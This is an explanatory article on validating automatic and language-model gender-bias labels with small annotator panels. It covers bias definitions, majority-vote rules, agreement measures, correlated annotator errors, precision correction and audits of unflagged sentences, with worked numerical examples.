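# Checking automatic gender-bias labels with small annotator panels and majority votes

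## What is being checked and how a small panel checks it

An automatic gender-bias label is a computer program's classification of a sentence as gender-biased or not. The program, or automatic labeller, may be a fixed rule that looks for certain pronouns near certain job titles, a classifier trained on labelled examples, or a large language model that receives a definition and a sentence and returns a one-word answer. Sentences it labels as biased are called flagged sentences. Researchers use automatic labellers to measure bias in collections too large for people to read, such as search results or online comments.

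Automatic labellers make mistakes, so researchers commonly check their labels against human judgments. They ask a panel of usually three to five annotators to judge a sample of the same sentences, merge the votes into one label per sentence, and report how often that label matches the program's. Most sentences have no known correct label, so the panel's votes have to serve as the reference, and their value depends on how the annotators understood "gender-biased".

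### Sentences and definitions

Some sentences are easy to label. Doughman and Khreich (2022), in *Gender Bias in Text*, count "A programmer must always carry his laptop to work" as biased because it uses "his" for programmers in general. They count "John, a programmer, always carries his laptop to work" as unbiased because "his" refers to one known man. A general sentence with "his/her" has a separate label, "avoiding bias". A program that only looked for "his" near a job title would give the first two sentences the same label.

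Bias is harder to label when it takes the form of praise. The annotation guidelines for *What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026), a study of Arabic YouTube comments, give "A woman is a jewel; a man must guard and protect her" as an example of benevolent sexism, which combines a warm tone with the suggestion that women are weak and need men's protection. A reader who attends to the compliment may well answer "not biased". For *GENDIS*, a set of YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) told annotators that benevolent sexism always counts as negative. The annotators still disagreed about short phrases such as the Igbo for "good woman", which some read as description and others as affirmation or stereotype.

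Some sentences mention gender without expressing bias. "Women made up 38% of last year's applicants" states a fact, and Koch and colleagues class "The woman in blue is the host" as neutral. Automatic labellers can mislabel such text. Bazaid and Zubiaga found that GPT-5.6 Terra, a language model from OpenAI, flagged neutral debate about gender roles and religious advice on modesty that their annotators had not considered sexist. It did so even when its prompt contained the annotators' definition of sexism.

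Published definitions of gender bias differ. *Proposed Taxonomy for Gender Bias in Text* (Hitti, Jang and colleagues, 2019) defines it as wording that implies "an inclination or prejudice against one gender". Its examples include the generic "he", the word "policemen", and stereotypes about either sex, such as "All boys are aggressive." Bazaid and Zubiaga count only sexism against women, meaning remarks that belittle, stereotype or discriminate against women, or excuse harm done to them. "All boys are aggressive" falls outside that definition, and the sentence about the programmer with his laptop probably does too, since it leaves women out without demeaning them.

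Mousavian, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Rankings*, looked for a different kind of bias in passages from search results. They asked whether a passage leans toward men, toward women or is neutral, and told the labeller to weigh how often gendered words occur and how evenly the passage treats the genders. One passage they present as correctly labelled "male" is a clinical note about a nine-year-old patient who arrived with "his mother". Hitti and colleagues would have no reason to call it biased, because "his" refers to a particular boy.

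The counts depend on the definition used. When Bazaid and Zubiaga replaced their definition in GPT-5.6 Terra's prompt with a gender-neutral one, the number of comments it wrongly flagged rose from about 206 to 238 in a test set of 1,347, and some of the additional comments criticized men.

The programmer, the jewel and the clinical note are all open to argument under a short definition such as "a preference for or prejudice against one gender over another", which *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) takes from earlier work. Such vagueness is also common in research on bias in language systems, as opposed to bias in sentences. Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers in that field and found that even papers about the same task often used different conceptions of bias. O'Connor (2021) reproduces the opening of their article for students in *Social NLP*.

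A check may also cover only one kind of bias. Hitti and colleagues had crowdworkers label candidate sentences only for Gender Generalization, their term for a gendered pronoun used for a gender-neutral person. By their account, "A boy will always want to play with his ball" is a stereotype but not a Gender Generalization. An annotator who follows the instructions must therefore answer "no", which does not mean that the sentence is unbiased.

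### The steps of a check

In a hypothetical example, a researcher has 100,000 sentences, and an automatic labeller flags 1,000 of them as biased. The researcher draws 100 of the flagged sentences at random, and four annotators each judge all 100. On 82 of the sentences, at least three of the four annotators answer "biased".

How the sample is drawn limits what the check can measure. *Gender Attribution in Causal Beliefs* (2026) used the language model GPT-4o to label which gender a message mentioned, not whether the message was biased. For the check, the researchers drew 100 messages that the model had labelled male and 100 that it had labelled female. This sample can show how often those two labels are right, but not how many gendered messages the model missed, because any such messages were outside the sample.

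A small language model screened 77,603 YouTube comments and labeled 16.8% of them sexist. Bazaid and Zubiaga sampled from both the comments labeled sexist and the rest, but oversampled the first group so that it made up 41.9% of the sample. This means annotators read fewer harmless comments, but the share of sexist comments in the sample no longer reflects the share on YouTube.

The annotators then receive guidelines with a definition, examples, and rules for awkward cases. Bazaid and Zubiaga described eight types of sexism and five kinds of comment that mention women without being sexist, and showed similar sexist and non-sexist sentences side by side. Researchers often test whether annotators have understood the guidelines. The annotators for *Gender Attribution in Causal Beliefs* trained on five labelled examples and then had to get at least three of four test cases right. Mousavian and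 colleagues hid a question with a known answer in every batch and discarded the work of anyone who got fewer than 80% of these right. They also wrote the guidelines to match the instructions in the language model's prompt, because if people and the model work from different definitions, their labels may differ even when neither has made a mistake.

Each annotator should judge alone and without seeing the automatic label. In *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026), a study of gender in machine-written stories, two authors independently labelled 300 stories using the automatic judge's definitions, without seeing its labels. The evidence for hiding the label is strong. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators, in which those who saw a language model's suggestion beside each text readily adopted it. When the model was scored against these assisted labels, its F1 score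 (a single number that combines precision and recall, both explained below) rose by as much as 0.56 on some labels.

Whether annotators judge alone also matters. The panel for *The Confidence Trap* (2026), a study of gender bias in language models, had three lay annotators and one expert, and decided by majority vote. Lay annotators who did not know an occupation could consult the expert. This is a sensible way to avoid random guesses, but the expert's opinion may then influence more than one of the four votes.

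Next the researcher combines the votes into a majority label by a rule fixed in advance. With three annotators and two possible answers, two votes always decide. Four annotators can tie, and under a three-of-four rule a tie counts as "not biased". With more than two possible answers, three annotators can each choose a different one. Koch and colleagues let annotators call a gender-related comment negative, positive, neutral or unsure. A majority had found 4,443 comments gender-related, and on 362 of them no two annotators chose the same one of these four answers. They set those comments aside as unresolved, while Mousavian and colleagues sent passages with a three-way split to an expert.

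The last step is to compare each majority label with the automatic one and count the matches. In the invented example, the labeller had marked all 100 sentences as biased and the panel's majority label matched for 82 of them, so the confirmation rate is 82%.

### Precision, recall, accuracy and agreement

A small example shows how the usual measures differ. Suppose 20 sentences each have a reference label, which the check treats as correct, and six are labelled biased. The automatic labeller flags five sentences as biased, four of them correctly.

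| | Reference: biased | Reference: not biased |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4 | 1 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 13 |

Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are biased, here 4 of 5, or 80%. Recall is the share of biased sentences that the labeller flags, here 4 of 6, or 67%. Accuracy is the share of all judged sentences, flagged and unflagged, whose automatic label matches the reference, here 17 of 20, or 85%.

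Precision and recall can differ widely. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's test, GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted with the annotators' definition and some labelled examples, flagged 89% of the comments that the panel considered sexist (recall). Of all the comments it flagged, the panel considered 71% sexist (precision).

When bias is rare, accuracy can make a labeller look better than it is. In the batch of 20, a program that flagged nothing would be 70% accurate. In real data, Mousavian and colleagues' annotators found 636 of 893 search passages neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have been 71% accurate. GPT-4o, without examples in its prompt, scored 77%.

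If the panel's labels are correct, the 82% in the invented example is an estimate of precision. It does not measure recall or accuracy, because nobody has checked the 99,000 unflagged sentences.

Inter-annotator agreement compares the annotators with one another, before anyone brings in the program. The simplest version is raw agreement, the percentage of sentences to which annotators give the same label. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, warns that it can overstate reliability, especially when one label is much more common than the other, because people who mostly answer "not biased" will often coincide by luck. Chance-corrected scores subtract that luck. The formula for the best known of them, Cohen's kappa, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, is

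kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two annotators judge 100 sentences. Both call 10 biased and 80 unbiased, and they disagree on the other 10, with each annotator calling five of those biased. Raw agreement is 90%. Each annotator says "biased" 15% of the time, and two people answering at random at that rate would agree on 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.85, or 74.5%, of sentences. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. If they had instead agreed on 45 biased and 45 unbiased sentences, with the same 10 disagreements, expected agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.80.

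With more categories, annotators agree by chance less often. For *SPAGBias* (2026), two linguistics researchers sorted 100 stories by which of four roles a character played, and agreed on 93. The agreement expected by chance was only 18%, so Scott's pi, a measure closely related to kappa, was 0.91, only slightly below the raw agreement of 0.93.

For larger panels, Fleiss' kappa applies the same correction to pairs of annotators. Four annotators form six pairs. All six agree when the vote is unanimous, but only three agree when it is three to one, so a sentence that just passes a three-of-four rule contributes 50% agreement. In Bazaid and Zubiaga's data, all three annotators agreed on 65.9% of comments. Based on their vote counts, an average pair agreed on about 77%, against roughly 51% expected by chance, which gives their reported Fleiss' kappa of 0.53. The same panel's agreement can therefore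 be reported as 66%, 77% or 0.53. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected score, can also be calculated when some labels are missing. On both scales, 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, and by a common convention values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong. These scores measure only consistency, so annotators who misread the guidelines in the same way will still score high.

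### Three meanings of a correct label

Precision and accuracy both presuppose a correct label, and for gender bias that phrase has at least three meanings.

The correct label may mean the one that the guidelines imply. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call this kind of annotation prescriptive in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. The researchers write down one view and ask annotators to apply it regardless of their own opinions. Koch and colleagues describe their work as primarily prescriptive, and under their guidelines "He's the man of the house" is negative because it enforces a gender role. Disagreement then suggests that an annotator made a mistake or that the guidelines have a gap. Röttger and colleagues found that detailed guidelines increased agreement in an experiment on hate speech, but no guidelines cover every sentence, and annotators fill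 the gaps with their own judgement.

A label may also count as correct if most people in some population, such as English-speaking adults or the readers of a certain newspaper, would give it. The check then resembles an opinion poll, so it needs a named population and enough people drawn from it. Röttger and colleagues say this takes dozens of annotators per text, if not hundreds, and cite a study of toxic language that gathered labels from 641 people for just 15 texts. Three or four annotators are too few to represent a population, however carefully they work.

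Finally, the panel may be checking what each reader perceives, in which case every reader's label is correct. Röttger and colleagues call both this and the opinion-poll case descriptive annotation, but the two need different data, since a poll can end in one majority answer and a record of perceptions should keep each reader's answer. In *Fifty Shades of Bias*, Hada, Seth and colleagues (2023) treated bias as perceived and as a matter of degree. They defined it as systematic, unequal treatment based on gender, encouraged their 20 annotators to trust their instincts, and had them pick the most and the least negatively biased of four sentences at a time. From these choices they computed a score between 0 and 1 for each sentence.

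How to interpret a three-to-one vote depends on which meaning is used. Suppose the sentence about the jewel is one of the 82 confirmed sentences, and a single annotator called it unbiased. If the guidelines class benevolent sexism as bias, that annotator made an error and the majority corrected it. If the question is what a population thinks, four answers are a very small poll, and the true split could easily be close to even. If the question is what readers perceive, all four labels are correct, and taking the majority discards one of them.

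## What a three-of-four rule does to individual judgments

A panel's majority labels and its members' individual judgments have different error rates. The panel's error rates depend on its voting rule and on its annotators' sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the chance that an annotator labels a biased sentence "biased", and specificity is the chance that an annotator labels an unbiased sentence "not biased". The calculation is simplest if every sentence has a correct label, all annotators have the same sensitivity and specificity, and their mistakes are independent.

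### From one annotator to a panel

Let q be the chance that one annotator calls a particular sentence biased. It equals the sensitivity if the sentence is biased, and 1 − specificity if it is not. All four annotators say "biased" with probability q⁴. Exactly three say so with probability 4q³(1 − q), because any of the four may be the one who dissents. A three-of-four rule therefore confirms the sentence with probability 4q³(1 − q) + q⁴. For any panel, the chance that at least k of n annotators say "biased" is the sum, for every j from k to n, of

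C(n, j) × q^j × (1 − q)^(n − j),

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j annotators out of n.

Suppose each annotator has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%. Each annotator then labels a biased sentence as biased with probability 0.8, and at least three of four do so with probability 4 × 0.512 × 0.2 + 0.4096, or 81.9%. For an unbiased sentence, each annotator's probability of labeling it biased is 0.2, and the same formula gives a 2.7% chance that at least three do so.

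| Rule | Biased sentences confirmed | Unbiased sentences wrongly confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 80.0% | 20.0% |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 10.4% |
| Three of four | 81.9% | 2.7% |
| Four of four | 41.0% | 0.2% |
| Three of five | 94.2% | 5.8% |

The rules for three and five annotators miss biased sentences at the same rate as they wrongly confirm unbiased ones. The three-of-four rule is stricter, missing 18.1% of biased sentences and wrongly confirming 2.7% of unbiased ones. It finds barely more biased sentences than a single annotator would, so nearly all the benefit of adding three annotators is in rejecting unbiased sentences.

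Whether that is a good use of the annotators depends on how common bias is among the sentences they judge. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) works out when majority voting is the best rule for two labels, and the answer depends on the balance between the classes as well as on the annotators' reliability. With the annotators above, each "biased" vote multiplies the odds that a sentence is biased by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each "not biased" vote divides them by 4, so a two-to-two vote leaves the odds unchanged. If 80% of flagged sentences are biased, a tied sentence still has an 80% chance of being biased, yet the three-of-four rule labels it unbiased. Among unflagged sentences, of which perhaps 5% are biased, a three-to-one vote for "biased" raises the chance only to 46%, yet the rule labels the sentence biased. If the aim is to make as few mistakes as possible, the rule is too strict for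 flagged sentences and too lenient for unflagged ones.

### What to do with ties

Four independent annotators who each label a sentence correctly with probability q split two to two with probability 6q²(1 − q)². If their sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, they split on 15.4% of biased and unbiased sentences alike. The rate falls to 4.9% if both are 90%, and rises to 37.5% if the annotators label by coin toss.

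*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) defines majority voting as choosing the label that "at least half of the annotators" gave. Both labels meet that condition in a two-to-two split, so the researcher has to add a rule for ties. Counting ties as unbiased gives the three-of-four rule. Counting them as biased gives a two-of-four rule, which confirms 97.3% of biased sentences and 18.1% of unbiased ones. Breaking ties with a coin toss gives 89.6% and 10.4%, the same rates as a two-of-three rule, so adding the fourth annotator makes no difference to them.

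Sending ties to a fifth person gives the same result as having five people judge everything (94.2% and 5.8%), because a fifth vote cannot overturn a three-to-one majority. It also takes less work, since the fifth person reads only about one sentence in seven. The results match only if the fifth person judges like the other four, which is less likely if they know they are settling a dispute.

Dropping ties can make the automatic labeller look more accurate than it is. Suppose 80% of flagged sentences are biased, and each of four annotators independently marks as biased 90% of the biased sentences and 50% of the unbiased ones. The annotators tie on 4.9% of the biased sentences and 37.5% of the unbiased ones, so most of the dropped sentences are the labeller's mistakes. The confirmation rate rises from 82%, with ties counted as unconfirmed, to 93%, while the labeller's true precision on the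 full sample is still 80%.

### Majorities without agreement

Four annotators who judged each sentence by tossing a coin would confirm about 31% of sentences under a three-of-four rule, because five of the 16 equally likely outcomes have at least three heads. Three such annotators would confirm 50% under a two-of-three rule, and they would always produce a majority because they cannot tie.

Salminen, Kamel and colleagues (2021), in *The Problem of Majority Voting in Crowdsourcing with Binary Classes*, warn that this guarantee can give researchers false confidence in their labels. In their data on online hate, three labellers agreed unanimously on only 28.4% of items, compared with the 25% expected if each had labelled by tossing a fair coin. A larger panel can reveal close splits that a panel of three would miss. With ten labellers, 4.11% of items ended in a tie. Salminen and colleagues suggest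 having five or more people label a small part of the data to check whether agreement holds up.

Annotators who expect bias are a more worrying case. If four people ignore the sentences and say "biased" 80% of the time, they confirm 81.9% of them, matching the 82% in the invented check. Their votes alone would not reveal the problem, because careful annotators with 80% sensitivity would produce the same mix of unanimous, three-to-one and tied votes if every sentence in the sample were biased. In both cases, any two annotators agree on 68% of sentences, the rate expected by chance, and kappa is zero. The researcher can distinguish the two cases by adding sentences known to be unbiased, which careful annotators will mostly reject.

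### From the confirmation rate back to precision

A panel confirms two kinds of flagged sentence: biased ones that it recognizes, and unbiased ones that it mistakes for biased. Hence

confirmation rate = precision × panel sensitivity + (1 − precision) × (1 − panel specificity).

Solving for precision gives

precision = (confirmation rate + panel specificity − 1) / (panel sensitivity + panel specificity − 1).

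Epidemiologists know the second formula as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues) derives it in the same way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers as correct or incorrect. Here the panel is the imperfect test, so the rates in the formula are those of the voting rule, not of a single annotator.

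Applied to the 82 confirmed sentences out of 100, the formula gives very different answers for different annotators.

| Each annotator says "biased" of: biased sentences | unbiased sentences | Panel confirms: biased sentences | unbiased sentences | Precision implied by 82% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 81.9% | 2.7% | about 100% |
| 90% | 50% | 94.8% | 31.3% | 80% |
| 95% | 70% | 98.6% | 65.2% | 50% |

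An 82% confirmation rate is thus compatible with a labeller whose "biased" labels are all correct and with one whose "biased" labels are wrong half the time. The lower rows assume that annotators often call unbiased sentences biased. This is plausible here because a program has already mistaken these sentences for biased, and whatever misled it, such as a heated but neutral debate about gender roles, may well mislead people too. An annotator who almost never calls ordinary prose biased could still misjudge half of these sentences.

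Lee and colleagues show that the raw confirmation rate overstates precision when true precision is below a certain threshold and understates it when true precision is above. The threshold is the panel's false-confirmation rate divided by the sum of that rate and its miss rate. For the annotators in the first row, the threshold is 13%, so the confirmation rate will nearly always understate precision. It is 86% in the second row and 98% in the third, so the confirmation rate will usually overstate precision there.

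Some combinations of rates give impossible results. If annotators recognized only 75% of biased sentences and wrongly labeled 20% of unbiased ones as biased, the formula would give a precision of 111%. Edwards and colleagues explain that such results arise when the observed rate could not have come from the assumed sensitivity and specificity. In a sample of 100, chance may also produce them.

The denominator of the formula, panel sensitivity + panel specificity − 1, measures how well the panel distinguishes biased sentences from unbiased ones. It is 0.79 in the first row and 0.33 in the third. At zero, the panel confirms both kinds equally often and the formula is undefined. Small errors grow large well before the denominator reaches zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that corrected estimates can degrade sharply as the denominator falls, and their variance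 grows with the inverse of its square. If the panel had confirmed 79 sentences instead of 82, the implied precision would drop by about four points in the first row and nine in the third.

The correction requires the panel's error rates, and the best way to get them is to have the panel label some sentences whose labels are already known. Applying the voting rule to the panel's votes on those sentences gives its sensitivity and specificity directly, without assuming that annotators err independently. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity and a raw rate of 30%, Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 items with known labels are needed for a confidence interval less than ten percentage points wide, even with unlimited test data.

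A medical example from Edwards and colleagues shows how imprecise the correction can be with fewer known cases. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, but the test's specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, and the corrected figure had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the figure itself. The known cases must also resemble the cases under study. If the known unbiased sentences are textbook examples, a panel's specificity will look better than it is on the hard sentences that a labeller wrongly flags.

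### Condorcet's jury theorem

The usual reason for trusting a majority over an individual is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. Suppose a group must choose between two answers, one of which is correct, and each member independently chooses correctly with the same probability, greater than one half. The theorem holds that a larger group (of odd size, to avoid ties) is more likely to reach a correct majority, and that this probability approaches 1 as the group grows. If each member is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time with three people, 94.2% with five and 96.7% with seven. If members are right less than half the time, a larger group does worse.

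The theorem concerns simple majorities. Under a three-quarters rule, adding annotators can reduce the share of biased sentences the panel confirms. Four annotators, each with 70% sensitivity, confirm 65% of biased sentences under a three-of-four rule. A hundred such annotators under a 75-of-100 rule would confirm only about 16%, because the share of "biased" votes tends to be close to 70%, below the required 75%.

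Members must also be better than chance on each kind of sentence, not just overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the example of judges, who must be right more often than wrong about both the guilty and the innocent. The annotators in the third row of the table fail this test because they label 70% of unbiased sentences "biased". With simple majority voting, three of them wrongly confirm 78% of those sentences as biased, and five wrongly confirm 84%.

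Finally, there has to be a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. That answer can come from guidelines but not from readers' individual perceptions. If the standard is the majority view of a population, an annotator drawn at random from that population is more likely than not to share it, except where opinion is evenly split. But the probability may be only slightly above 50%, and the three-of-four rule cancels that advantage for many sentences. A sentence that 55% of the population calls biased has only a 39% chance of getting at least three of four votes. The chance exceeds 50% only when more than about 61% of the population calls it biased.

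### Shared errors and effective votes

Independence is the hardest of Condorcet's assumptions to meet. Putting annotators in separate rooms prevents them from copying one another, but does not make their errors statistically independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists common causes that make voters right or wrong together, such as shared evidence, concepts and methods. Annotators read the same sentence and the same guidelines, so a compliment that hides a stereotype is likely to mislead several of them at once.

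Suppose four fifths of biased sentences are overt, and each annotator recognizes 92.5% of those. The remaining fifth are subtle, like the one about the woman who is a jewel, and each annotator recognizes 30% of them. Average sensitivity is still 80%. But a sentence that one annotator misses is probably subtle, so the others will probably miss it too, and the correlation between any two annotators' errors is 0.39. The three-of-four rule now confirms 79% of biased sentences, slightly fewer than one annotator would. If unbiased sentences divide in the same way, into four fifths that are clear and one fifth that look biased to 70% of annotators, the rule wrongly confirms 13% of them, compared with 2.7% when errors are independent. The strict rule therefore loses much of its main advantage.

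A simple formula expresses this loss as a smaller panel. If n independent annotators are each correct with probability p, the number of correct votes has variance np(1 − p). If every pair of annotators has error correlation r, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, as *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sets out. The share of correct votes then varies as much as it would in an independent panel of size

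n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Four annotators with an error correlation of 0.4 provide as much information as 4/2.2, or about 1.8, independent ones. Five are equivalent to about 1.9 and ten to about 2.2, and adding more can never raise the figure above 1/0.4, or 2.5. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed for numerical estimates that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as a smaller number of independent ones.

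The formula describes how steady the vote share is, but the majority's accuracy has to be calculated separately. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of language models that predict stock prices, proves for one standard model of correlated votes that the accuracy of a three-person majority falls steadily as correlation rises, until it equals that of a single voter. If each voter is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.4, the majority is right 82.5% of the time under this model, compared with 89.6% for independent voters.

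Adding annotators can reduce error only up to a limit. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that, as a panel with shared causes of error grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that those causes make the typical voter wrong more often than right. In the example, a very large panel deciding by simple majority would recognize every overt sentence and miss every subtle one, so it would find 80% of biased sentences, the same share as a single annotator.

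A correlation of 0.4 is higher than the human labels in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) imply, and closer to what the paper measured among language models. It used three data sets in which 100 people had judged each item, most of them about whether one sentence follows from another. Ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. At that level, four annotators would be worth about 2.7 to 3.2 independent votes. But the correct label in those data was the majority view of the 100 people, so a mistake that most of them shared would have counted as correct. Correlation may well be higher where guidelines define bias in a way that many readers do not share.

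### Estimating error rates without known labels

When no sentence has a known label, researchers can try to infer the annotators' error rates from the votes alone. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do this for errors in patient records. Their model treats the correct label of each item as unknown and gives every annotator a separate set of error rates. With two labels, the probability of a particular pattern of votes is

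precision × (chance of these votes if the sentence is biased) + (1 − precision) × (chance of these votes if it is unbiased),

where each chance is a product of the annotators' individual probabilities. "Precision" appears here because the sample contains only flagged sentences. In general it is the share of biased sentences in the sample.

The fitting procedure can start from the majority labels and use them to estimate how often each annotator errs. It then uses those error rates to recalculate how likely each sentence is to be biased, re-estimates the error rates from the new probabilities, and repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing.

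The result is a weighted vote in which an annotator's "biased" and "not biased" votes can have very different weights. For example, if an annotator labels 95% of biased sentences and 70% of unbiased ones "biased", their "biased" vote multiplies the odds of bias by only about 1.4 (0.95/0.70), while their rarer "not biased" vote divides the odds by 6 (0.30/0.05). A simple majority vote would give both votes the same weight.

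On paper, four annotators are enough. The model has nine unknowns: four sensitivities, four specificities and the precision. Four yes-or-no votes can form 16 patterns, whose frequencies supply 15 independent numbers. In practice 100 sentences pin the unknowns down poorly. The three kinds of annotator in the earlier table would on average produce these votes:

| Implied precision | 4 votes for "biased" | 3 votes | 2 votes | 1 vote | 0 votes |
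|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 41 | 41 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| 80% | 54 | 28 | 11 | 5 | 1 |
| 50% | 53 | 29 | 14 | 4 | 0 |

The last two rows describe a labeller that is right four times out of five and one that is right half the time, yet they differ by at most three sentences in any column. Chance alone could easily produce a difference that small in a sample of 100.

Estimation is difficult partly because a sample of flagged sentences may contain few unbiased ones. At 80% precision there are about 20, and the model has to estimate four specificities from them without knowing which sentences they are. At 100% precision there are none. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, note that the standard fitting method often returns error probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely believable. Their software avoids this by adding prior assumptions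 roughly equivalent to eight imaginary ratings per annotator and class at 60% accuracy. With only 20 unbiased sentences, those imaginary ratings would noticeably affect the estimates.

*Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that the general model often overfits small data sets and describes a simpler "one-coin" version, which has fewer unknowns because it gives each annotator a single accuracy. That version assumes that sensitivity and specificity are equal, so it rules out, without evidence, annotators like those in the last two rows, who are much better at recognizing biased sentences than at clearing unbiased ones.

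The Dawid–Skene model also assumes that annotators' errors are independent among items with the same correct label, and its estimates can be badly wrong when they are not. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients. A model that assumed independence, fitted to samples of 500 to 5,000 patients, typically overestimated the sensitivity of the two correlated tests by about nine percentage points, and in some settings by almost 40. It also tended to underestimate how common the disease was. The usual diagnostic plots identified the correlated pair in only 12% of data sets, and wrongly pointed to the other two tests in 65%.

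Modelling the correlation explicitly does not solve the problem for a small panel. *Latent Class Analysis*, an article on diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, cites earlier simulations in which different forms of dependence were usually very hard to tell apart with ten or fewer tests, even though they gave substantially different estimates of accuracy.

The choice between Dawid–Skene and a plain majority vote depends on which failure is more likely. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) compares them in two situations. When most annotators answer at random and a few are experts, Dawid–Skene identifies the experts, who would be outvoted under majority rule. When there are two types of item and some annotators are expert in only one, the model gives those annotators too much weight and mislabels the other type. Gender-bias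 labeling is prone to the second failure, since someone who reliably spots insults may not notice a patronizing compliment. If all four annotators overlook the compliment, the model will classify it as unbiased and count their shared mistake as evidence of their accuracy.

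## What an accuracy figure from a small sample measures

A check can mislead even when the panel makes no mistakes, because the panel reads only a sample. Suppose the four annotators in the invented example labelled all 100 sentences correctly and confirmed 82 of them. Then about 820 of the labeller's 1,000 flags are probably right, but we still don't know how much bias the labeller missed.

### Checking only flagged sentences

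This 82% estimates only the labeller's precision, though a researcher might call it accuracy. The panel would on average confirm the same share of flags whether the labeller missed ten biased sentences or 10,000.

Precision can be much higher than recall. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) tested the service that attaches labels such as "rude" or "porn" to posts on the social network Bluesky. Two of the authors judged posts safe or unsafe, and a third settled their disagreements. Of 1,000 posts that carried a label, they judged 83.7% unsafe, which is the service's precision. They also read 1,000 posts drawn at random from the network and judged 27 unsafe. The service had labelled only six of those 27, a recall of 22%.

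Precision is enough for some purposes. In *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026), a language model selected valid arguments for a test set, and three outside annotators judged 72 of the arguments it kept. They confirmed 67 as valid, or 93%, which the paper correctly calls the model's precision. Only the kept arguments had to be valid, so it did not matter how many valid ones the model had discarded. But a claim about how common gender bias is in a collection also depends on how many biased sentences the automatic labels missed.

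### Auditing unflagged sentences

To estimate how much bias the labeller missed, the panel has to read sentences that the labeller did not flag. Suppose it reads 100 of the 99,000 and finds none biased. If 3% of the unflagged sentences were biased, a sample of 100 would contain no biased sentences about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). By the general "rule of three", if something never occurs in n independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

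Up to about 3% of the unflagged sentences, or about 2,970, may therefore be biased. With 820 correct flags, recall could range from 820 / (820 + 2,970), or 22%, to 100%. The share of biased sentences in the whole collection could range from 0.8% to 3.8%. Accuracy would be about 97% even in the worst case, because nearly all the sentences are unbiased and unflagged.

Showing that recall is at least 80% would take a much larger audit. At that recall, the labeller would have missed at most 205 biased sentences, or 0.2% of the unflagged ones. To show this, the panel would have to read about 1,450 unflagged sentences and find none biased. Even a labeller with 89% recall would pass that test only about a quarter of the time.

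Lawyers have the same problem when they use software to search large collections of documents for evidence. They call the share of unreviewed documents that are relevant "elusion". According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), the field developed an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which are enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, object that such samples estimate recall only coarsely, with a margin of error several times larger than the one advertised. The invented example supports their objection. If 24 of 2,399 unflagged sentences were biased, the estimate of recall would be 45%, with a range from about 36% to 55%.

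Repeating an audit until it passes makes a pass less informative. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes "accept on zero" tests, in which reviewers stop once a sample contains no relevant documents and otherwise resume reviewing and test again. The process is more likely to stop on a sample that, by chance, understates how many relevant documents remain. If 2% of unflagged sentences were biased, a sample of 100 would be clean 13% of the time. A researcher who adjusted the labeller's prompt after each failed audit, without improving anything, would have a 51% chance of a clean result within five attempts.

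Few studies of this kind have a ratio as unfavourable as 99 to one. Gunturi, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?*, searched Reddit for counter-stories, which are personal stories that challenge a racial stereotype. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 1,312 comments as counter-stories and rejected 5,226. The researchers then read about 100 comments, drawn from the rejected ones and from those under posts that had narrowly failed an earlier filter for stereotypes, because they thought misses were likely there. About 2% turned out to be counter-stories. The model had recognized one of these as a personal story but missed that it challenged a stereotype. In it, the writer described widespread cheating at their own school in response to the claim that Asian students cheat.

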